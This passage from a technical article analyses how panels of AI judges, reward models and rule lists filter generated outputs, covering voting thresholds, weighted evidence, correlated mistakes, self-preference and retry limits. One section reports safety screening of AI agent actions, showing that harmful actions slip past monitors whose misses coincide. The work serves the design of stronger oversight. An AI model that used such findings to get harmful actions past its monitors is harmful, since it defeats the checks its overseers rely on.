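| Wrong answers approved | 0.507 | 0.534 | 1.052 |
| Correct answers approved | 0.931 | 0.955 | 1.026 |

False approvals grew by the larger factor, so the condition for harm holds by a small margin. For a fixed mix of answers, these factors raise the odds of a bad release by about 2.5%, while requiring nine times as many judge calls.

Iyengar also applied the condition to each problem separately, because averages can hide differences between problems. The measure was the precision ceiling, the share of approved answers that are correct when the system can draw unlimited answers. Nine calls lowered this ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but gains on the others kept the average at about 0.72. The share of problems on which the system ended up with a correct answer also changed by only a fraction of a percentage point. On this benchmark, the extra calls mostly wasted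 money but did little harm overall.

The same eight judges gave the opposite result on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Going from one call to nine multiplied false approvals by 0.75 and true approvals by 1.07, which cuts the odds of a bad release by about 30%. The precision ceiling rose on 86% of the questions, and its average rose from 0.569 to 0.638. The extra calls raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points when the system could draw 4 answers and by 3.3 points when it could draw 16.

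A developer therefore cannot tell from the judges alone whether more votes will help, because that depends on whether the generator's typical mistakes on that kind of task fool most of the judges or only a few. When Iyengar fixed a total budget and counted each judge call as one generation, always making nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best plan even on GPQA, and 1.7 points short on MATH-500. Always making one call fell 2.6 points short on GPQA but only 0.1 points short on MATH-500.

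These judges probably do not match Han's example of checks doing harm, in which good outputs rarely pass every check. Iyengar fitted Beta distributions to the verdicts, and u + v was typically about 2.5 for correct MATH-500 answers and 14 for wrong ones. Combined with the average approval rates, this gives v_g of about 0.2 and v_b of about 7. With these values, many correct answers but very few wrong ones have approval rates close to 1. Because v_b is much larger than v_g, Han's theory predicts that unanimous checks would keep helping.

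That prediction depends on approval rates near 1, where the data are least informative. With only eight verdicts per answer, a rate of 0.95 is hard to distinguish from a rate of 1. The fitted curve also implies that about 21% of wrong answers would be approved by at least six of the eight judges, but a third of them were. If the curve also underestimates the share of wrong answers with approval rates near 1, the failure rate under unanimity could hit a floor that the fit does not predict.

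## Combining strict and lenient checkers

Approval rates differ between checkers as well as between outputs. Copies of one model, like Watts and Sokol's checkers, have the same approval rate on a given output, but when a developer combines different models, some will be much stricter than others. To isolate the effect of differences between checkers, suppose again that each checker has one approval rate for all good outputs and another for all bad ones, and that the checks are conditionally independent.

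Checkers can differ widely in strictness. The language-model verifier mentioned earlier approved 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also list AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), which approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These figures give an idea of the range, but they don't establish which checker is better, because the test sets differ and the wrong answers given to the reward model were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes.

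*One note in three* (2026) describes two AI reviewers with the same prompt, instructed to refute alleged errors in AI-written medical notes whenever refuting them was defensible. The first refuted 90.6% of 5,898 allegations and the second 81.3%, so the second, more lenient reviewer let through about twice as many. A third call settled any split, so this was a two-out-of-three rule that stopped early when the first two agreed.

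### How the number of approvals is distributed

When checkers have different approval rates, the number of approvals follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the formula, which adds up every way of choosing which j checkers approve:

```
P(j approvals) = sum, over all sets A of j checkers, of
                 (product of a_i for i in A) × (product of 1 − a_i for i not in A)
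```

In practice it is easier to add the checkers one at a time. A new checker with approval rate a changes the distribution to

```
new P(j) = a × old P(j − 1) + (1 − a) × old P(j)
```

Take a panel of three lenient checkers with the language-model verifier's rates (a_g = 0.838, a_b = 0.336) and two strict ones with the reward model's (a_g = 0.608, a_b = 0.020). If half of all proposals are bad, the results are:

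| Approvals needed out of 5 | Good outputs that pass | Bad outputs that pass | Failure rate | Attempts per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 28.1% | 22% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 90.2% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 62.4% | 0.16% | 0.25% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 21.8% | 0.0015% | 1 in 14,000 | 9.2 |

With a threshold of three, the lenient checkers can release an output on their own, and about 77% of the bad outputs that pass have no approval from a strict checker. Raising the threshold to four requires at least one strict checker to approve, which reduces the rate at which bad outputs pass by a factor of about 30. Raising it from two to three reduces that rate only by a factor of six.

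When every checker must approve, the strict checkers largely determine how many good outputs are lost. A good output's chance of passing is the product of the checkers' approval rates, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. Adding one checker that approves 60.8% of good outputs loses about as many of them as adding ten that each approve 95%. Unanimity is still the right rule when the checkers test different requirements, such as safety and factual accuracy. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, a study of test suites used to decide which machine-learning models a company may deploy, Pollanen (2026) warns that a rule that tolerates some failed tests does not justify waiving mandatory requirements.

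Averaging the rates over checkers is much safer than averaging them over outputs. A theorem by Wassily Hoeffding, which Tang and Tang restate, implies that for a given average rate, the number of approvals varies most when all the checkers have the same rate. A checker that nearly always or nearly never approves adds little randomness. The binomial formula therefore overstates p_b and understates p_g if k is no higher than the average number of approvals for good outputs and at least one above the average number for bad ones. When three of five checkers must approve, using the average rates gives a failure rate of 6.8%, while the true rate is 5.0%. Requiring unanimity falls outside this range, and using the average rates then slightly understates the filter's cost.

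### The best rule for known rates

Counting approvals discards information about which checkers approved. Suppose one lenient and one strict checker from this panel disagree about an output. If only the lenient one approves, the two verdicts multiply the odds that the output is good by 2.49 × 0.40, or almost exactly 1. If only the strict one approves, they multiply the odds by 30.4 × 0.244, or 7.4. The count is one in both cases, although only the second pair of verdicts is evidence that the output is good.

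The likelihood-ratio test replaces the count with the score from Wald's sequential test, in which an approval adds ln(a_g/a_b) and a rejection adds ln((1 − a_g)/(1 − a_b)). Each checker now has its own pair of weights:

| | Lenient (language model) | Strict (reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | +0.91 | +3.41 |
| Rejection | −1.41 | −0.92 |
| Difference | 2.32 | 4.33 |

A strict checker's approval is strong evidence and its rejection is weak evidence, while a lenient checker's rejection is stronger evidence than its approval. The filter adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the checkers' verdicts and releases the output if the total reaches a threshold. As in the Odds Law, this total plus ln((1 − b)/b), where b is the probability that an output is bad before checking, is the log-odds that the output is good.

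No other rule does better with the same verdicts. Imagine listing every possible pattern of verdicts from safest to riskiest and releasing patterns from the top of the list until the average risk reaches the highest acceptable failure rate. A rule that skips a pattern and takes one from further down the list gets more risk for each output it releases. Going down the list in order is the same as lowering a threshold on the score, so the test releases the most outputs, and costs least per release, at any given failure rate. (To meet the target exactly, it may have to release the last pattern only some of the time.)

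Economists and engineers found versions of this rule decades ago. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that people with the same goal but different abilities should choose between two options by weighted majority, where someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). They assumed that each voter is equally reliable whichever option is correct, so a voter's approval and rejection count equally. The filter's rule does not assume this. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* credits Chair and Varshney with the corresponding rule for sensors, in which the weights depend on each detector's error rates. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of that field by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), lists it beside k-out-of-n and unanimity, which engineers call the AND rule. *Calibrate,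 Don't Curate* (2026) derives the log-odds weights for language-model judges, where a judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

### When weak checkers outvote a strong one

Return to the first example's generator and prices (b = 0.2, c = 0.5). A strong checker approves 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and a weak checker approves 60% and 40%. A developer who has one strong checker and adds two weak ones can easily make the filter worse:

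| Rule | Good outputs that pass | Bad outputs that pass | Failure rate | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong checker | 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two approvals out of three | 79.2% | 20.8% | 6.2% | 3.7 |
| Strong checker and at least one weak one | 75.6% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 4.0 |
| Two strong checkers, both approving | 81% | 1% | 0.3% | 3.1 |

The two-out-of-three rule releases outputs that the strong checker rejected and both weak ones approved, and half of these are bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that, if both options are equally likely to be right and both errors are equally serious, a group should follow a single expert whenever the expert's weight exceeds the sum of the others' weights. The strong checker's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and a weak one's is ln 1.5 = 0.41, so it takes six weak checkers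 to overrule the strong one.

The general version of their theorem adds one term for the prior odds and another for the payoffs. In the filter, the payoff term is strongly negative because a bad release usually does far more harm than another attempt. Weak checkers can then still matter, since a strong checker's approval alone may not be enough. The third rule in the table uses them this way and lowers the failure rate to 2.1%, but adding a second strong checker would lower it much further for less money.

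### The limit for a panel that is half strong and half weak

With many checks, three exponents summarise the choice. Each is the growth in ln(1/p_b) per check when the threshold is just low enough for most good outputs to pass. For identical checkers, the exponent was D(a_g||a_b).

**Plain counting.** A good output gets approvals from 90% of the strong checkers and 60% of the weak ones, or 75% overall, so the threshold must be just below 0.75 × n. For any number x above 1, Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a bad output reaches it:

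```
p_b ≤ x^(−0.75n) × (0.9 + 0.1x)^(n/2) × (0.6 + 0.4x)^(n/2)
```

The bound is tightest at x = 13.5, where the two brackets are 2.25 and 6. The exponent per check is then

```
0.75 × ln 13.5 − 0.5 × ln 2.25 − 0.5 × ln 6 = 0.65
```

The same x also gives the most likely mix of approvals when a bad output passes, which is 90% of the weak checkers and only 60% of the strong ones. Weak checkers' approvals are easier to get, so they make up for the missing strong ones.

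**Weighted approval.** Each strong check raises a good output's score by D(0.9||0.1) = 1.76 on average, and each weak check raises it by D(0.6||0.4) = 0.08. The mean of these two values is 0.92, so the threshold can be just below 0.92n. As in Wald's test, a threshold of T keeps p_b at or below e^(−T), so the exponent is 0.92 per check.

**Strong checkers only.** Every check now adds 1.76.

| Panel | Exponent per check | Checks per tenfold cut |
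|---|---|---|
| Half strong, half weak, plain count | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Half strong, half weak, weighted | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Strong only | 1.76 | 1.3 |
| Weak only | 0.08 | 28 |

If strong and weak checkers cost the same, the best use of the money is to replace the weak ones with strong ones. When every check counts equally, adding weak checks to a fixed number of strong ones makes this filter less reliable, even if the weak checks are free. This is because a strong check and a weak check together contribute 2 × 0.65 = 1.30, less than the strong check alone. With the right weights, the pair contributes 1.84.

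When every check runs, weak checkers are the better choice if they cost less than about 1/22 as much as strong ones. This is because the limiting slope is (1 − b) times the exponent, divided by the average price of a check, and a strong check provides about 22 times as much evidence as a weak one. If weak checks cost 1/50 as much, the money for one strong check buys 1.76 units of evidence from strong checkers, 1.80 from the weighted half-and-half panel and 4.05 from weak checkers. The mixed panel's figure is always between the other two. However, the weak panel would need 28 checks for each tenfold cut in the failure rate, and it may be hard to find that many checkers whose mistakes are unrelated.

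Mixing strictness for its own sake does not help with a very large number of checkers either. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, considered identical sensors that each send a short report to a centre, which chooses between two hypotheses. As the number of sensors grows without bound, using the same reporting rule for all of them is optimal. A developer who can adjust how strict a checking model is can therefore look for the one setting that gives the most evidence per dollar.

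### When plain counting loses little

Counting is exactly optimal when the difference between the approval and rejection weights is the same for every checker, because each extra approval then raises the score by the same amount. That difference is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

```
ln[ a_g × (1 − a_b) / (a_b × (1 − a_g)) ]
```

Two checkers can differ greatly in strictness and still have the same odds ratio. A checker that approves 90% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones has an odds ratio of 9, and so does one that approves 50% and 10%. A developer can count these two checkers' approvals equally without losing anything. Unequal weights help when some checkers are better than others at telling good outputs from bad ones.

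The lenient language model and the strict reward model have differences of 2.32 and 4.33, so an approval from the reward model should count as much as 1.9 approvals from the language model. In a panel split evenly between checkers with these two models' rates, the exponent is 1.13 with the best weights and 1.06 with plain counting, which is about 6% lower. For the strong and weak checkers, whose differences have a ratio of 5.4, plain counting lowers the exponent by 29%.

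Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, calculated the exponents for majority voting and for the best weights when crowd workers label items and both kinds of mistake count equally. If half the workers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, their formulas give 0.17 for majority voting and 0.27 for the best weights. These are lower than the filter's exponents because both error rates have to shrink quickly, while the filter can tolerate a moderate rate of false rejections. Gao, Lu and Zhou also prove that the two exponents are equal only if all workers are equally able. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) makes the same point about language models and notes that repeated samples from one model meet this condition.

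### Weights from estimated rates

In practice a developer has to estimate the approval rates from labelled outputs, and the lowest rates cause the most trouble. A checker that approves 2% of bad outputs has a 13% chance of approving none in a sample of 100. The estimated rate is then zero and the approval weight is infinite, so a single approval from that checker releases any output. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a smoothed estimate that adds one to the counts of right and wrong verdicts before taking the ratio. In this example, this would give an approval weight of about 4.1, while the true value is 3.4.

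They tested the estimates in simulations with five voters. When the voters' accuracies were random, unsmoothed log-odds weights needed about 60 test items per voter to beat a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The smoothed weights beat both at every sample size. When the accuracies were chosen to make the crude weights perform as badly as possible, 13 items were enough for the unsmoothed weights to beat them.

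Getting every weight nearly right takes far more data. For 20 checkers that are right 90% of the time, Berend and Kontorovich's theorem requires over 100,000 labelled items per checker to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every weight is within 0.1 of its true value. A normal approximation suggests that about 10,000 would be enough.

Fortunately, choosing outputs well does not require such accuracy. In the half-strong panel, a strong approval should count for 5.4 weak ones. If the threshold stays just below the average score of good outputs, other ratios give these exponents:

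| Weak approvals that one strong approval counts for | Exponent per check |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain counting) | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 5.4 (correct) | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

Approximate weights thus get most of the gain. The predicted failure rate is much more sensitive to errors in the weights, because the errors add up. If 20 weights are each too high by 0.1, the score overstates the odds that an output is good by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A developer can use approximate weights to rank outputs but not to predict the failure rate.

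Weights can also be estimated without labels. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating which outputs are good from the checkers' weighted verdicts and estimating each checker's accuracy from how often it agrees with those estimates. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that a version of this method has an exponentially small error rate. They also construct a case in which most workers guess at random and majority voting fails, but the method still works. However, they find that majority voting is more robust when the model of how workers make mistakes is wrong. The method assumes unrelated mistakes, so it can treat agreement as a sign of accuracy when the same outputs fool several checkers, as often happened with Iyengar's judges. If all the checkers share an error, no choice of weights can remove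 it.

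## Mistakes that different checkers share

Measurements from 2026 show that language models share many mistakes, even when different companies built them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual measure starts from the correlation between two judges' errors. For each judge, write 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, then correlate the two lists. The result is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. Let r be the average over all pairs of judges. If every judge has the same error rate e, the share of an n-judge panel that gets an item wrong has variance

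```
e × (1 − e) / n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

For m independent judges the variance would be e × (1 − e) / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If r stays the same, a panel's number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, no matter how many judges it has.

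*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label is the one most of 100 human annotators chose. SNLI is a similar task, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. Each task used 1,000 items.

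| Task | Mean correlation, r | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Shared mistakes are clearest when all the judges agree. On MNLI, the nine judges gave the same label to 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, where independence predicts 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. All nine were right on 290 items, where independence predicts about 30 at the same error rates. Correlation therefore makes unanimity much less reliable than the simple formula predicts, but requiring it also rejects far fewer correct outputs.

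Some of the shared errors are probably disputes about the label, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third of items on which human annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity does not explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

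### Panels with few effective votes can still help

Two other studies found similarly few effective votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges from five small open models and two prompts. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the mean correlation between judges was 0.21, which gives 3.51 effective votes. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used seven model families and three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked facts about products in an online shop. Their mean correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes.

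The product panel outperformed each of its members and agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review whenever the panel agreed with the program that had generated it. An expert audited 100 of these accepted labels on which the panel was unanimous and overturned none, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. However, these labels were also supported by the generating program's agreement, which a panel alone would not have.

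Stronger judges can have more correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 effective votes. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right on only 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective votes, which measures duplication among judges, does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

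### Why effective votes cannot replace n

The effective number, 2.18, cannot reliably replace n in the exponential formulas, because it describes the variance of an average. A strict filter's failure rate depends on how often nearly all checkers approve the same bad output, and averages and correlations do not determine how often that happens.

Suppose checkers approve 30% of bad outputs on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same bad output is 0.391, as on MNLI. Many patterns of shared mistakes fit these two numbers. In one, every checker approves the same 14% of bad outputs, and the rest have an approval rate of 18%. In another, no checker approves 48% of the bad outputs, and the rest have an approval rate of 57%.

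| Assumption | Bad outputs that pass 9 unanimous checks | Bad outputs that pass 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same approval rate for all, no correlation | 0.002% | almost none |
| 14% fool every checker | 14% | 14% |
| 48% fool no checker | 0.35% | almost none |
| Effective votes used in place of n | 7.2% | 4.8% |

Both correlated patterns have 2.18 effective votes at nine checks, yet their pass probabilities differ by a factor of 40. The substituted formula matches neither. With very many checks, its pass probability levels off near 4.6%, while the true limit is 14% in one pattern and zero in the other. As before, the pass probability depends on how common the most convincing bad outputs are.

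The effective number of votes can rise even as decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed and reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the response that the reversal would make wrong. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number had risen from 3.4 to 6.0. But a rule requiring 75% agreement was now right on only 79% of the pairs it kept. The errors were concentrated in one group of judges, which could not be seen from the average over all pairs.

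### Shared misses in safety screening

Most of these tests involve classification or choosing between two answers, and they count every kind of error. A filter's failure rate depends mainly on how often its checkers wrongly approve the same output, so the relevant correlation is between checkers' errors on bad outputs.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the test closest to safety screening. Four language-model judges and a list of 174 text-matching rules checked actions that an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database. They should have blocked 560 of these actions. If every checker must approve an action, a harmful one gets through only when all of them miss it.

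| Pair of checkers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge halved the misses, but would have cut them about tenfold if the judges' errors were independent. The rules were slightly less accurate than that judge, yet cut the misses eightfold. If a request for human review also counts as a miss, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Adding the rules reduced the 19 misses to two.

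Yang also defines an effective number of layers, which is the number of independent checks that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

```
effective layers = ln(share missed by both) / ln(√(p₁ × p₂))
```

The two judges in the table count as 1.3 layers, and the rules paired with a judge count as 1.9. Unlike Kish's number, this layer count reproduces the joint miss rate by construction, but only for the panel that Yang measured. It does not predict how much a third checker would add.

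The test included no attacker who adapted to the checkers. It also did not establish that the rules and judges make independent mistakes, partly because they so rarely missed the same action. On a set of actions mostly outside the rules' intended domain, the rules missed 52.9%. If a checker misses half of the bad outputs and its mistakes are unrelated to the other checkers', adding it can at best halve the number that get through.

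Other screening tasks show the same clustering. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), many of the high-risk errors made by panels of three models were unanimous. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge true claims that had been made false by changing a number or a name. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three models approved 15.9% of those with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name. These rates are 3 and 18 times, respectively, what they would be if the models erred independently.

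### Checkers that favour their own errors

A checker can also share mistakes with the generator, which raises a_b, the approval rate for bad outputs, even when there is only one check.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six vision-language models that answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. On average across five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Leniency alone could explain this, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them, and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

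All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. A matching second solution from the same model is therefore weak evidence that the first is correct, even though the model could not copy it.

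In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy improves if a generator keeps trying until one checker approves, which is this filter with n = k = 1. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving a problem.

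### Programs written in several versions

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. They hoped that programmers who worked independently would make unrelated mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs by different programmers on a million inputs and found that failures coincided far more often than they would if the programs failed independently.

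Eckhardt and Lee explained why. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. For two programs written separately by the same kind of team,

```
chance that both fail = average of θ²
                      = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that programs fail 0.1% of the time on most inputs but half the time on the hardest 1%. Each program then fails on 0.6% of inputs. Two programs fail together on one input in 400, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give one in 28,000. A bad output's approval rate plays the same role in the filter as θ does here.

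Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two different methods of development, A and B. As Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain, the variance then becomes a covariance:

```
chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B
```

The covariance is small if the inputs that are hard for one method are not especially hard for the other. It can also be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than it would if their failures were independent. It therefore helps to use methods that tend to fail on different inputs, but choosing programs from different authors or companies does not guarantee this.

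Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. They kept 48 programs that had passed a first screening, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had the same bug, computing the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same.

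Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the worst majority failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, voting only reduced failures from 429 to 419, because it could not remove an error that most programs in a group shared.

### Making checkers differ

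Adding a different model usually helps more than calling the same one again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated calls to Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated calls to MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, ten calls are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes. In the product-checking study, three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

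But choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Even using a different type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched a decision model's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that model was confidently wrong.

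Strong and weak judges make less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between them on RewardBench. This is partly because two judges with very different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. With these judges' average error rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.5. A weak judge also adds little evidence, so low correlation alone is not a reason to include it.

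Giving the same models new information can help more than adding models. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges a trusted reference text, the judges no longer unanimously approved any of the altered claims. On a separate set of 190 false scientific claims, the number approved unanimously fell from ten to zero, although the judges' errors were still somewhat correlated.

Those are best-case results, because a live system has to find its own references. Zhou and Lin tested a simple search tool on the scientific claims, requiring a majority of judges to approve each claim both before and after seeing the retrieved text. False approvals fell from 21% to about 2%, but approvals of true claims also fell from 60% to about 30%, which would roughly double a filter's attempts per release. Relying only on the reference check raised the approval rate for self-contradictory claims from 1.3% to 14%,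 but requiring both approvals avoids that increase.

Jin and colleagues' method obtains new evidence from the same image. It finds a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then asks the model to report that detail without showing it either answer. It uses only that observation to decide whether to keep the approval. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that solved the problem again independently.

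**Programs.** Yang's rules helped because they missed different harmful actions than the judges did, not because they were especially accurate. Adding a set of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate for harmful actions by a fifth, but the added rules caught none of the harmful actions that any panel of three judges had approved. A developer should therefore judge a new checker by how many bad outputs it catches among those that the existing panel approves.

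A simple program offers a further advantage if it might be completely free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby studied a nuclear reactor's protection system that paired complex software with a much simpler hard-wired backup. They asked how likely the backup was to have any design fault at all, instead of how often it would fail. A design fault is a permanent property, so the failure of the complex system on one occasion gives no information about whether the backup has one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied. For a language-model check paired with a program that should catch every bad output,

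```
chance that a bad output passes both  ≤  a_b × (chance that the program has a fault)
```

If a_b is 5% and the program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 0.05%. Multiplying the two probabilities requires knowing both, and evidence about one may change the estimate of the other. It also requires a program that could plausibly catch every bad output, which a list of suspicious phrases could not. Even then, 0.05% is an average over programs the developer might have written. The actual program has a 99% chance of letting no bad outputs through and a 1% chance of letting through as many as 5% of them, and running it on more requests does not average out that risk.

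## Retry limits and requests with few good outputs

The calculations so far used one bad-output rate, b, for all requests. But a generator may answer one request correctly almost every time and another almost never. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems on an average of 27% of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. With the actual solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second generator may not help much, since Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems.

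First-attempt accuracy does not show how many requests have few good outputs. In the arithmetic experiments in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, models had 32 attempts at each problem. A small DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right at first and 98% within 32 attempts. A larger one got 14% of six-digit multiplications right at first and 84% within 32 attempts. If every multiplication had the same 14% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would reach 99%. Failing 32 times does not prove that a model can never solve a problem, but a filter with a retry limit may have to treat a request that rarely succeeds the same as one that never does.

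### When every proposal is bad

If every proposal for a request is bad (b = 1), any output the filter releases is bad. With unlimited retries, the filter is certain to release one eventually, as long as p_b is above zero. More checks only delay the release, which takes 1/p_b attempts on average.

Suppose 1% of requests are hopeless in this way, and the other 99% have b = 0.2. With the checkers from the first example (a_g = 0.9, a_b = 0.2, c = 0.5) and unlimited retries, the results are:

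| Rule | Failure rate, ordinary requests | Failure rate, all requests | Cost per release, ordinary requests | Cost per release, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.08% | 1.08% | 6.9 | 25 |
| 14 of 20 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1.00% | 13.8 | 60,000 |

The overall failure rate cannot fall below 1% for any n and k. Under the 14-of-20 rule, each hopeless request takes about 540,000 attempts, so these few requests account for nearly all of the total cost. With the average b of 0.208, the original formulas would give a failure rate of 1 in 2.1 million at a cost of 14. That failure rate would be correct if each request got a single attempt, but with retries, hopeless requests get far more attempts than the others.

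The filter can still work on a request with very few good outputs, as long as good proposals are much more common than bad ones that pass. If one proposal in a thousand is good, the 14-of-20 rule takes about 1,000 attempts and has a failure rate of 0.18% on that request.

### Refusing after R attempts

The remedy is to stop after R attempts and refuse the request. Let s be the chance that one attempt at this particular request ends in a release. Then

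```
chance of refusal       = (1 − s)^R
chance of a bad release = b × p_b / s × (1 − (1 − s)^R)   ≤  R × p_b
average attempts        = (1 − (1 − s)^R) / s
```

The bound R × p_b holds because there are at most R attempts, each releasing a bad output with probability at most p_b. It does not depend on b, so it also covers requests that an attacker chooses because the generator handles them badly. But it assumes that p_b is right for those requests, and an attacker may also find requests whose bad outputs are unusually convincing.

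If p_b is one in a million and R is 10, a hopeless request ends in a bad release at most once in 100,000 times. The filter makes ten attempts instead of a million and then refuses. The price is that it also refuses some requests it could have answered. If good outputs nearly always pass, the chances are:

| Bad-output rate for the request | Refusals, R = 10 | Bad releases, R = 10 | Refusals, R = 100 | Bad releases, R = 100 |
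|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4 million | almost none | 1 in 4 million |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in a million | almost none | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 170,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 in 106,000 | 37% | 1 in 16,000 |
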